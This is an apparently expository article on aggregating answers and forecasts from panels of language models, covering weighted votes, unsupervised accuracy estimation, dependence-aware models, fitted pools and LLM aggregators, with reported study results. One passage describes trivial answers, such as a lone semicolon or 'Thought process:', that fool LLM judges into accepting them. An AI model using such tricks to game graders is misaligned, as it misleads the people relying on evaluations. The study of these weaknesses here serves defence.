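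Even a multiplier that passes this test can worsen forecasts on questions where the systems share a blind spot. Suppose the pooled forecast is 70% on a set of questions. Nine-tenths are ordinary, and the event happens in 85% of them. The other tenth fall in a blind spot, and the event happens in half of them. The overall frequency is 81.5%, so moving every forecast to 81% improves the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.151. On the blind-spot questions, however, the score worsens from 0.290 to 0.348. A builder who suspects a particular blind spot should therefore score those questions separately before extremizing them along with the rest.

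## Fitting weights to past performance

A plain majority vote gives a model that is right 90% of the time no more influence than one that is right 70% of the time. A builder who knows how accurate the models are can weight their votes instead. For a question with two possible answers, the usual weight is the log odds of being right:

weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that guesses gets 0. The answer whose judges have the larger total weight wins.

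The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If both answers start out equally likely, a vote from the 90% judge multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and a vote from a 70% judge multiplies them by 7/3. When judges err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose the 90% judge disagrees with three 70% judges. The three have a total weight of 2.54, so they win, and in such cases they are right 59% of the time. But if the three are copies of one another, their votes count as one vote with a weight of 0.85. The 90% judge should then win, and its answer has a 79% chance of being right. The accuracies and votes are the same in both cases, so the builder can't determine which verdict to accept from accuracy weights alone.

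A judge's two votes can also need different weights. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful posts and 30% of harmless ones. A flag triples the odds that a post is harmful (0.9 ÷ 0.3), while a pass divides them by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1). If half the posts are harmful, this judge is right 80% of the time, and a weight based on that figure would make a flag multiply the odds by four and a pass divide them by four.

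*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight ln((K − 1) × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)) for questions with K options, and proves that no other rule is more accurate when the models err independently. With four options, a 90% accurate model gets a weight of 3.30 and a 70% accurate model gets 1.95, so two 70% models that agree outvote the 90% model, which they couldn't do with two options. Agreement counts for more with four options because two models that err independently would usually pick different wrong options. But if they pick the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM, the answer shared by the two 70% models is about as likely to be right as the 90% model's answer.

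Weights fitted to a small test are imprecise. If a judge's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 50 labelled cases will typically be off by six or seven percentage points, and an error of that size can put its weight anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.18.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Labelled cases are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the votes alone. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by guessing the right answers, for example by majority vote. It calculates each judge's error rates as if those guesses were correct, uses the rates to reweight the votes and get new answers, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

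This can work because accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three judges there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. A agrees with B and with C on 66% of questions each, and B and C agree with each other on 58%. If we assume the judges do better than chance, solving the equations gives back 90%, 70% and 70%.

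Now suppose that B and C are copies. A still agrees with each of them on 66% of questions, but B and C agree on all of them. The same equations now give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A only 66%. Dawid and Skene's method gives the same result. B and C always form the majority, so they look perfect from the first step, and their weights grow until A, the best judge on the panel, has no influence.

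A better calculation can't fix this, because two perfect judges and one that is right 66% of the time would produce the same pattern of votes as two copies that are right 70% of the time and a judge that is right 90% of the time. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit both explanations equally well however many votes we collect. A few labelled cases would help a lot. If the copies are right 70% of the time, there is a 97% chance that they make at least one mistake in ten labelled cases, which would rule out their being perfect.

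Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy without labels in two ways. One searches for the accuracies that best reproduce how often the models give each combination of answers. The other combines the votes with an unweighted rule, treats the results as correct and scores each model against them. Their main derivations assume that the models err independently given the right answer, but they also extend the theory to cases where this doesn't hold.

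The gains in their tests were mostly small. With GPT-4o and three smaller models, weighting raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback (choosing the better of two responses), from 89.3% to 90.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health program in India. The best single model beat the weighted vote on MMLU, at 91.0%, but identifying that model would require labels. Across 16 panels and the three datasets, the first way of estimating the weights beat a majority vote in 47 of 48 comparisons.

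They also tested both voting methods on the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these and the weighted vote on 24.8%. A majority vote can be right on such a question only if the other two models both have the right answer and the tie happens to break their way, so a score of 17.2% implies that about 34% of the questions were ties. The weights probably helped mostly by breaking those ties in favor of the more accurate pair. They would rarely have changed the verdict on the remaining questions, where the wrong answer had more votes than the right one.

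### The surprisingly popular answer

A rule that Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 can overturn a mistaken majority. Suppose we ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and also ask each person what share of the crowd will say yes. In this invented example, 60% say yes, and on average they expect 90% of the crowd to agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is that 86% will say yes and 14% will say no. Since 40% say no, "no" is more popular than people expected, and the rule picks it.

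The rule works only if a minority knows the right answer, and it works best when that minority also knows that most people are wrong. If everyone believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expects 90% to say so, then "yes" gets 100%, which is more than predicted, and the rule picks the wrong answer. The rule fails in the same way for a panel whose members all share a blind spot.

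Ai and colleagues replace the predictions with past data on how often one model gives a certain answer when another model gives a particular one. In a simulation with four independent models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in human crowds. But the simulation and the theorem behind it assume independent errors, which excludes shared misconceptions. They don't show how well the rule would work on questions where most models have learned the same falsehood and one hasn't.

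Their own alternative, inverse surprising popularity, instead gives extra credit to models that usually agree, because it is based on how predictable the votes would have been if the other models had answered differently. It was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation. In one of their examples, two models are always right and the other two guess. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied at two each. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the wrong answer, because the agreement between the two good models was predictable, while the inverse rule picks the right one.

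That is the correct choice in the example, but two copies of a model that is right 60% of the time would also always agree with each other and agree with each guesser half the time. The inverse rule would give these copies the same extra weight, because their past pattern of agreement is the same as that of two perfect models.

### Modelling the links between judges

Other methods allow for judges that err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. Each judge has its own tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, a number that makes joint yes votes more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. The log odds that the right answer is yes are then

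constant + sum of a weight for each judge that voted yes + sum of a weight for each pair that both voted yes

The weight for a pair can be negative, so that two yes votes from near-copies count for little more than one. If the couplings are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the pair terms cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote, though the researchers still allow for the couplings when they estimate its weights.

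They also prove that ignoring the couplings can cause errors that no number of extra judges will fix. For example, suppose about 70% of judges pass a typical harmless post and about 90% flag a typical harmful one, but one harmful post in ten has a disguise that makes 90% of judges pass it. An aggregator that assumes independence classifies the disguised posts as harmless, so it misses a tenth of the harmful posts, even with a thousand judges. An aggregator that accounts for the pattern catches them, because only about 70% of judges pass a harmless post, so a 90% pass rate must mean the post is disguised.

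This works only because harmless posts never produce that much agreement. On most real panels, nearly every judge passes an obviously harmless post, and a disguised post would get the same votes. The correction can detect a shared error only if that error produces a different pattern of votes than a correct answer would.

The researchers tested the method with ten judges, including three Claude models, two DeepSeek models and three Llama models. They fitted everything without labels and used the labels only to score the results. The figures are percentages of cases right:

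| | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Same couplings for both answers | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Different couplings for each answer | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

Allowing for couplings between judges improved on the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points, much more than Ai and colleagues found. On the summaries, the judges were nearly independent when the summary was bad and strongly linked when it was good, so their agreement was itself evidence about whether a summary was good. The main comparison omits the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the panel was worth its cost.

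The method needs a lot of votes. With ten judges, the most flexible version has 110 tendencies and couplings to estimate, and the results above used between 1,000 and 3,000 cases. The method also assumes that links between pairs of judges are enough to describe how their votes are related. Chen found that pairwise statistics underestimated how often a whole panel fails, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for large panels. Without labels, the method takes the "right answer" to be whichever hidden yes-or-no variable best explains the votes. That variable might be something else that affects the judges, such as whether a post contains a swear word.

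### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this last problem more directly. It assumes that several hidden factors affect all the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are things like length or style. The method first separates the direct links between particular judges from the wider patterns that the hidden factors cause. It then has to identify which factor is quality.

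For numerical scores, the default assumption is that quality causes the strongest shared variation. If length affects every judge's scores more than quality does, this assumption is wrong and the aggregator will score length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is doubtful. Users can also compare the hidden factors with visible features of the text. On a set of peer reviews, one factor that the method had classed as bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

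The method had the lowest error on all six numerical scoring datasets tested. The largest reported gain, 26.8% on UltraFeedback, is relative to a majority vote, which is an odd way to combine numerical scores. Compared with the plain average, the method reduced the error by 9% on UltraFeedback and by 17% on average across the six datasets.

For yes-or-no questions and choices between two responses, they tested two versions of CARE, one that treats quality as a continuous scale and one that treats it as two categories. The panels had 11 to 20 fairly small models. The figures are again percentages right:

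| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE, continuous | CARE, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid and Skene's method did 10 points better than the majority vote on one dataset and 15 points worse on two others, and a builder could not have told from the votes which to expect. In Kohli's tests, weighting also helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The two-category version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six datasets, but the continuous version did worse than the majority on three. The choice of assumptions therefore mattered as much as the decision to model shared bias.

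Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges worthless answers of a kind known to fool language models, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:". A majority of the judges accepted the semicolon 44% of the time and "Thought process:" 67% of the time. The two-category version of CARE reduced both figures to zero, but it still accepted 37% to 50% of the answers that used the other four tricks.

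### Fitting weights to known outcomes

Labels are easier to get in forecasting, because events eventually happen or don't. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench data on 70 AI forecasters to test whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered the same questions. In each group, they used the model with the best Brier score as the benchmark and tested every pair of the other models, 1,121 pairs in total. They fitted each pair's weights on half the questions and scored the pair on the other half.

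A linear pool with fitted weights matched or beat the benchmark for 28.1% of the pairs, compared with 6.2% for the plain average. The log-odds pool did so for 4.6% of the pairs with equal weights and 7.5% with fitted ones. Adding more models made little difference. At least one linear pool succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups when the pools had two models, in 12 with three, and in 11 with four or five.

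Much of the gain came from weights that added up to less than 1, which lowered the pooled probabilities. In an ordinary linear pool the weights add up to 1, but the researchers let them add up to anything. In a group of nine older models, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, for a total of 0.68. If both models gave a probability of 70%, the pool gave 48%. This pair scored 0.152, while the benchmark, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.180. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79.

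Weights that total less than 1 lower every forecast, which helps if the models lean toward "yes", as Spiro found other models do. So the fitted linear pool was partly correcting a shared error, using information from the outcomes that the forecasts lacked. The log-odds pool probably did worse because the researchers fitted it without a constant term, so it could pull forecasts toward 50% but couldn't shift them all toward "no". In the group of nine, the fitted linear pool succeeded for 27 of 28 pairs and the fitted log-odds pool for only two.

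If most of the improvement comes from the correction, one model might be enough. The researchers checked this by recalibrating each weaker model separately with Platt scaling. The best recalibrated model matched the benchmark in seven of the 16 groups and matched the best pair in only two. Pairing therefore seems to add something, but the comparison favors pairs. A group of 18 models has 17 weaker models and as many as 136 pairs, so there were many more chances for a pair to score well by luck. The researchers also left the benchmark uncorrected, although someone with the same labelled cases could have recalibrated it too.

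The "11 of 16 groups" result overstates what a builder could achieve by choosing a pair in advance, because it uses the pair with the best test score in each group. The 28.1% figure counts all the pairs, so it doesn't have this problem. If anything, it is a little low, because choosing the benchmark by its test score favors a model that was lucky on those questions.

The split between fitting and testing is a bigger concern. Many ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. In the main analysis, the researchers split the data at random by part, so closely related parts could end up in both the fitting half and the test half. The two halves also cover the same dates. The results show that the weights work on more questions of the same kind from the same period, but not that they would have worked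 the following month.

### Fitted aggregators that barely beat 50%

Douven fitted two aggregators to 15 models' forecasts on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. On the newer questions, the plain average scored 0.313, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the forecasts converted to a probability) scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

Both are large improvements on the average, but the neural network's Brier score was still worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, and the regression's was only slightly better. If two of the regression's 80% forecasts had turned out wrong instead of right, its score would have risen to 0.254. Fitting recovered some information that averaging had lost. Given one true and one false statement, the regression gave the true one the higher probability 63% of the time and the neural network 66%, while the average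 did no better than chance. But most of the improvement in the Brier score came from making less confident forecasts.

The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. This can make sense when models share errors. If two models' forecasts are both ten points too high and one also reflects useful information, subtracting the other cancels the shared error and keeps the information. Douven sees the weights as evidence that the aggregator uses differences between the models' errors, since models with less correlated errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (a correlation of 0.48). With only 15 models, though, that correlation could easily be chance. Regressions also tend to produce large positive and negative weights when their inputs are very similar and there are few data.

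Douven then searched for a simple formula that imitated the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converted the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the newer questions, almost as good as the regression with all 15 models. But the difference between two probabilities is never more than 1, so this formula can't give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, and it gives exactly 50% whenever the two models agree. Because about half the statements were true, forecasts in that range would typically score between 0.25 and about 0.30 even if they were unrelated to the outcomes, so 0.243 is only weak evidence that the formula is informative. About half of the 94 questions were also among those Douven used to find the formula.

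Negative weights are risky when the correlation between models' errors can change. Suppose two models' errors average zero, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 1.24 for the better model and −0.24 for the other, which give a mean squared error 5% lower than the better model's alone. If the correlation later falls to 0.4, the same weights give a mean squared error 30% higher than the better model's, while a plain average of the two models gives one 11% higher.

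### When the questions change

Fitted weights reflect the models' performance on old questions. Suppose a content filter combines three judges, one that was right on 90% of the labelled posts and two that were right on 70%. Users then adopt new slang, and the first judge's accuracy on new posts drops to 60% while the other two stay at 70%. The first judge's weight should now be 0.41, but the aggregator still uses 2.20, which is enough to outvote the other two together. It therefore overrules them whenever they agree against the first judge, even though they are now right in 78% of those cases.

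In Douven's study, the change came from models recalling outcomes from their training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data could have included the outcomes of nearly all 160 older questions, while GPT-5.4's could have included only 27. Sonnet was right on 70% of the questions from before its training data ended and 44% of the later ones. Weights fitted to the old questions can reward a model for recalling answers, which doesn't help with forecasting. Douven points out that this made the test harder for the fitted aggregators, which still beat the average.

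Rewording the questions can be enough to make fitted weights perform badly. If two models each give a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, weights that add up to 0.68 produce a combined forecast of 34% for passing and 34% for failing. Those weights suit questions where "yes" is usually the less likely answer, but they would do badly on the same questions asked the other way around.

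Fitted weights are most useful when there are many more labelled cases than weights, and the models either differ a lot in accuracy or share a bias that stays the same across batches of questions. With only 50 or 100 cases, it is safer to keep equal weights and fit a single correction to the pooled forecast. To check whether the weights will last, the builder should fit them on older questions and test them on newer ones, keeping related questions on the same side of the split. The fitted aggregator has to beat both the equal-weight pool and the best single model, each recalibrated on the same older questions. When a provider updates a model, the builder needs new labelled cases to refit its weight, because the old weight was fitted to the previous version.

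## Letting a language model combine the answers

A fitted aggregator uses only the panel's votes or probabilities, while an LLM aggregator can also read the reasons given for them. Suppose four models give a bill an 80% chance of passing by the end of June because it has just cleared a committee. A fifth gives it 10% because the legislature adjourns on June 12. The linear pool is 66%, which is a poor forecast whether or not the fifth model has the date right. A language model with a search tool could check the date and move to about 10% if it is right or about 80% if it is wrong. Without the tool, it would have to guess whether the date is right.

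### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

In the simplest design, a language model reads all the answers and chooses the best one. Unlike a vote, this works for essays and code reviews, where no two answers are identical, and it can choose a good answer that only one model gave. But the result can't be better than the best answer the panel gave.

In another design, called mixture-of-agents, several models respond to the question and an aggregator combines their responses into a new answer. In the version that *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses as a baseline, the prompt includes a warning that some responses may be "biased or incorrect" and allows the aggregator to adopt one of them or work out something better. The aggregator can therefore join the correct first half of one solution to the correct second half of another, but the warning doesn't help it tell which parts are correct.

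*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared the two designs on 42 mostly open-ended tasks, from debugging software to writing a policy on organ allocation. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. In one design, three other models acted as judges and chose the best answer. In the other, Claude Sonnet wrote a synthesis. The same judges then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. The chosen answers had a win rate of 81%, and the syntheses 18%.

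Part of that gap comes from the judges grading their own choices. When two different models did the grading, the win rates were 61% and 31%. The comparison also puts synthesis at a disadvantage because Sonnet wrote the syntheses, while Opus, a larger model from the same family, wrote the answers they were compared with.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also give a simple condition for when choosing from a mixed panel pays off. Let M be the average quality of the panel's answers, O the average quality of the best answer to each question, and B the quality of the best single model. If the chooser gets a fraction s of the way from M to O, it beats the best single model when

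s > (B − M) ÷ (O − M)

With M = 60, O = 80 and B = 70, the chooser has to close more than half the gap between an average pick (M) and a perfect one (O) to beat B. In a panel of copies, O is barely higher than M, so the chooser can improve only slightly on an average pick.

### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

Forecasts make a cleaner test, since events eventually show who was right. Alur and colleagues, whose corrections for hedging came up earlier, also compared ways of combining their ten runs of o3 on each of 498 ForecastBench questions:

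| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average without the highest and lowest forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Language model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Language model writes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches, and overrides the average only when highly confident | 0.1125 |

Having the language model pick one forecast was no better than taking a run at random, which scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. Having it write a new forecast without searching was also worse than averaging. The researchers read the aggregator's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. In a plain average of ten forecasts, an outlier gets only a tenth of the weight.

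The supervisor reads the ten lines of reasoning and lists the points where they differ, such as how often similar events have happened. It then searches for facts that might settle those points, makes a new forecast, and rates its confidence (high, medium or low) that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if the rating is high. Otherwise it keeps the plain average.

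The supervisor's forecast was closer to the outcome than any of the ten runs on 3.8% of the questions (about 19), compared with 0.6% (about three) for the aggregator that didn't search. An average of the ten runs can never be closer than all of them.

The supervisor's advantage over the plain average is small, though. A difference of 0.0015 across 498 questions adds up to 0.75 of squared error. Changing a single forecast from 90% to 20% on an event that doesn't happen reduces squared error by 0.77, so one question could account for the whole gain. The researchers don't report a significance test for this difference. They did test the gap between their complete system and superforecasters, which was more than twice as large (0.0034), and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.15).

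Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the supervisor is good at combining forecasts, because it also received new evidence. Letting the runs search at all improved the average forecast's score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, which is six times the supervisor's gain. A fairer test would give the supervisor's search results to all ten runs, let them forecast again and take the average. If the new average also scored 0.1125, the searches would explain the gain.

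The supervisor also differs from the other two language-model methods in that it falls back to the average. If the aggregator that scored 0.1168 had replaced the average on only a tenth of the questions, chosen at random, it would have scored about 0.1143. The fallback alone can therefore keep a poor aggregator's score close to the average's, but an aggregator can beat the average only if its overrides are better than the forecasts they replace.

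Extra searches could also leak the outcomes, because the events had already happened by the time of the test. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. Removing the forecasts flagged for leaks changed the score by only 0.0002, but that check left out the supervisor step. The supervisor's advantage is so small that a few leaked outcomes would matter.

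Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested what models gain from reading one another's reasons without any new searches. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read all three forecasts and explanations, and forecast again. The researchers took the median each time. When all three models had the same background information, the median forecast's probability for the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8% (geometric means, calculated from the researchers' logarithmic score). This was the only statistically significant result in four tests, and the researchers didn't adjust for running four. Three copies of the same model did slightly worse after reading one another's forecasts, though that could be chance.

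The gain was about the same size when each model started with different facts, which suggests that it didn't come from sharing facts. But the extra facts hadn't clearly improved the models' first forecasts, so there may have been little worth sharing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that studies of this kind report both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

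### Training a model to aggregate

A language model may combine answers badly because it was never trained to combine them. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AggLM, to do this. They took about 40,000 math problems with known answers, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solve each one 128 times, and divided the solutions into groups of eight. They then gave a second copy of the model each problem with a group of solutions, told it that any, all or none of them might be correct, and had it write its own solution.

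The aggregator was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it leads to a reward. The reward was 1 if the aggregator's final answer matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't.

The choice of training examples mattered. The most common answer was right in nearly three-quarters of the groups, so an aggregator could earn most of the rewards by copying the majority. The researchers therefore kept every group in which the majority was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the aggregator scored 50.0% after training on this mixture, compared with 46.7% after training on all the groups and 46.1% after training only on groups with wrong majorities.

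These are the percentages of problems solved on AIME and on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority of eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Trained aggregator | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight right | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

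Without training, the aggregator beat the majority vote on two contests and lost to it on the other two. After training, it beat the vote on all four, by 3 to 5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so 4 points is little more than one problem, but the trained aggregator also beat the vote when the solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, by 1 point on AIME 2025 and 8 points on HMMT 2024. So an aggregator can be useful even if it is weaker than the models whose solutions it reads, perhaps because finding a mistake in a solution is often easier than solving the problem.

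Most of the improvement came on problems where the most common answer had few votes among the eight solutions. When nearly all the solutions agreed, the trained aggregator did about as well as voting. Systems that make the same error usually agree in this way, so this training may do little to correct shared errors.

### Checking the point where the reasoning splits

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where most of the panel is wrong and a minority is right. Its method, AgentAuditor, breaks each model's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that forks wherever the models start to reason differently. At each fork, a language model reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the sounder reasoning.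 This way, it doesn't have to compare several long solutions at once.

In one AgentAuditor example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three pizzas of each kind, or six in total. One model added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and another counted a seventh person who wasn't eating. Both mistakes are easy to see at the step where they happen, and AgentAuditor picked the remaining branch.

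The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. They varied which branch had more supporters so that the auditor couldn't learn to follow the majority.

They compared the method with two other uses of a language model. The "judge" reads the complete solutions and picks one, while the "solver" works the problem out again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the percentages right were:

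| | Majority right | Majority wrong, minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 |
| Judge | 89.6 | 6.7 |
| Solver | 76.9 | 34.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 |

The first row is true by definition. A method that overrides the vote gains in the right-hand column and loses in the left-hand one, so its value depends on how common each situation is. AgentAuditor loses 2.7 of every 100 cases in which the majority is right and recovers 65.4 of every 100 in which only a minority is right. It improves on the vote unless the first kind of case is more than 24 times as common as the second. The judge loses 10.4 and recovers 6.7, so it would help only on a panel where the second kind outnumbered the first by about three to two.

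The other two methods performed inconsistently across tests. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions where only a minority of the panel was right, the judge recovered the correct answer 72.7% of the time and the solver 3.6%, though the solver had done better than the judge on GSM8K. AgentAuditor recovered it 81.8% of the time. Across four reasoning tests and four ways of organizing the panel, AgentAuditor's overall accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than a majority vote's.

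Some of this improvement comes from the extra training. On 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, the vote was right 59.9% of the time and the judge 58.5%. AgentAuditor reached 60.9% without training and 63.4% with it. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, the vote scored 29.8%, the judge 30.5%, and AgentAuditor 32.3% without training and 34.2% with it. Examining the forks helped even without training, but only by 1 to 2.5 points.

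AgentAuditor chooses between competing answers, so it can't correct the models when they all agree. In the MuSiQue test, the three models agreed on 40% of the questions, and their shared answer was right only 37.6% of the time. No model had the right answer on 83% of the questions that the majority vote got wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have raised accuracy from 29.8% to only about 42%.

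### Questions without a checkable answer

In the tests where an LLM aggregator beat a vote or an average, it could usually check something, such as a calculation or a supplied passage, or bring in evidence that the panel lacked. Where it could only weigh one opinion against another, as in the forecasts without new searches, it had no new information to add and did worse than averaging. Being able to check an answer isn't always enough, as the untrained aggregator's results in mathematics show.

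Some questions have no single right answer, but parts of an answer can still be checked, such as the factual claims in a research report. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran the same research agent eight times per task. The aggregating model had tools to fetch the final answers, search a run's working record for keywords and read any stretch of its steps, but it couldn't search the web.

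On difficult medical questions that call for a long answer, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 against a list of grading criteria. A synthesis of the final answers from eight runs scored 15.7, and a synthesis of summaries of the eight runs' records scored 7.4. An aggregator that could look things up in the full records scored 28.0. Across six tests and three models, this aggregator beat the synthesis of final answers by an average of 2.4 to 5.3 points and added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs. Much of the evidence found during the runs was in the records but not in the final answers.

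The medical scores partly reflect coverage, since an answer scores higher for including many relevant points and an aggregator can collect them from eight runs. On BrowseComp, where each question has one short answer that is hard to find, the same aggregator got 56.0% right, compared with 53.3% for the synthesis of final answers, a difference of four questions out of 150.

Other comparisons also suggest that the format of the question matters. In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), a synthesis based on full working records beat a majority vote on eight of nine datasets; the exception was a multiple-choice medical test. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), the best language-model summarizers beat voting on AIME and on a multiple-choice test, but voting was competitive on yes-or-no questions about cause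 and effect. When only two answers are possible, a synthesis can't produce a new one. Many safety panels ask yes-or-no questions, so they may have less to gain from synthesis. These studies compare against votes, so they don't show whether an LLM aggregator would beat a plain average of probabilities.

The best model at answering questions isn't necessarily the best at combining answers. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended responses, ranged from 78.3% to 91.2% depending on which model combined the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best aggregator and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst, although Gemini did well on the same test by itself. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, the model that was worst at solving AIME problems was an accurate summarizer. Builders should therefore test candidate models on combining answers.

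Some disagreements between models can't be settled by checking facts. Suppose five models rate how offensive a post is. An aggregator that reads their reasons might find that one model missed a quotation mark and treated the quoted words as the writer's own view, or it might look up a slang term that several models misinterpreted. But if all five interpreted the post correctly and disagree only about how offensive it is, the aggregator's rating is just a sixth opinion. Using it as the final answer gives that opinion all the weight, instead of the one sixth it would get in an average of all six ratings.

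One safeguard, adapted from the supervisor's fallback rule, is to keep the average unless the aggregator identifies a specific fact or error that justifies changing it. The builder can then have someone check a sample of those facts, and use labelled cases to count how often the changes improve the answer.

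## When a language model aggregator repeats the panel's mistake

Suppose a buyer asks five models whether a used car has an open safety recall. Four say no, because the dealer's listing mentions a completed recall repair. The fifth says yes, because that repair was for a different recall. An LLM aggregator that reads all five answers could still tell the buyer that the car is fine, and it could get there in four ways:

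- It has the same blind spot as the four models, and also assumes that one repair settles the matter.
- It counts a single listing as four confirmations.
- It favors the four explanations because they are fluent and detailed.
- Its summary leaves out the fifth model's objection, so the buyer never learns that there was something to check.

The buyer gets the same wrong answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. Showing the aggregator the listing only once would help with the second problem but not the first.

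### An aggregator with the same blind spot

A model is more likely to adopt another system's error when it already found the wrong answer plausible, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). An aggregator will often find a panel's shared mistakes plausible, because it has usually learned from text similar to the panel's. Testing an aggregator with random wrong answers can therefore make it look safer than it is.

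Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper, faster kind of model built to make judgments. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and combining the two kinds of judge helped little. Similar training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions that only the human raters followed.

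*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) studied AI panels from individual judgment through aggregation. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study compared the results with the human record at each stage, from the first reviews to the decision of the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

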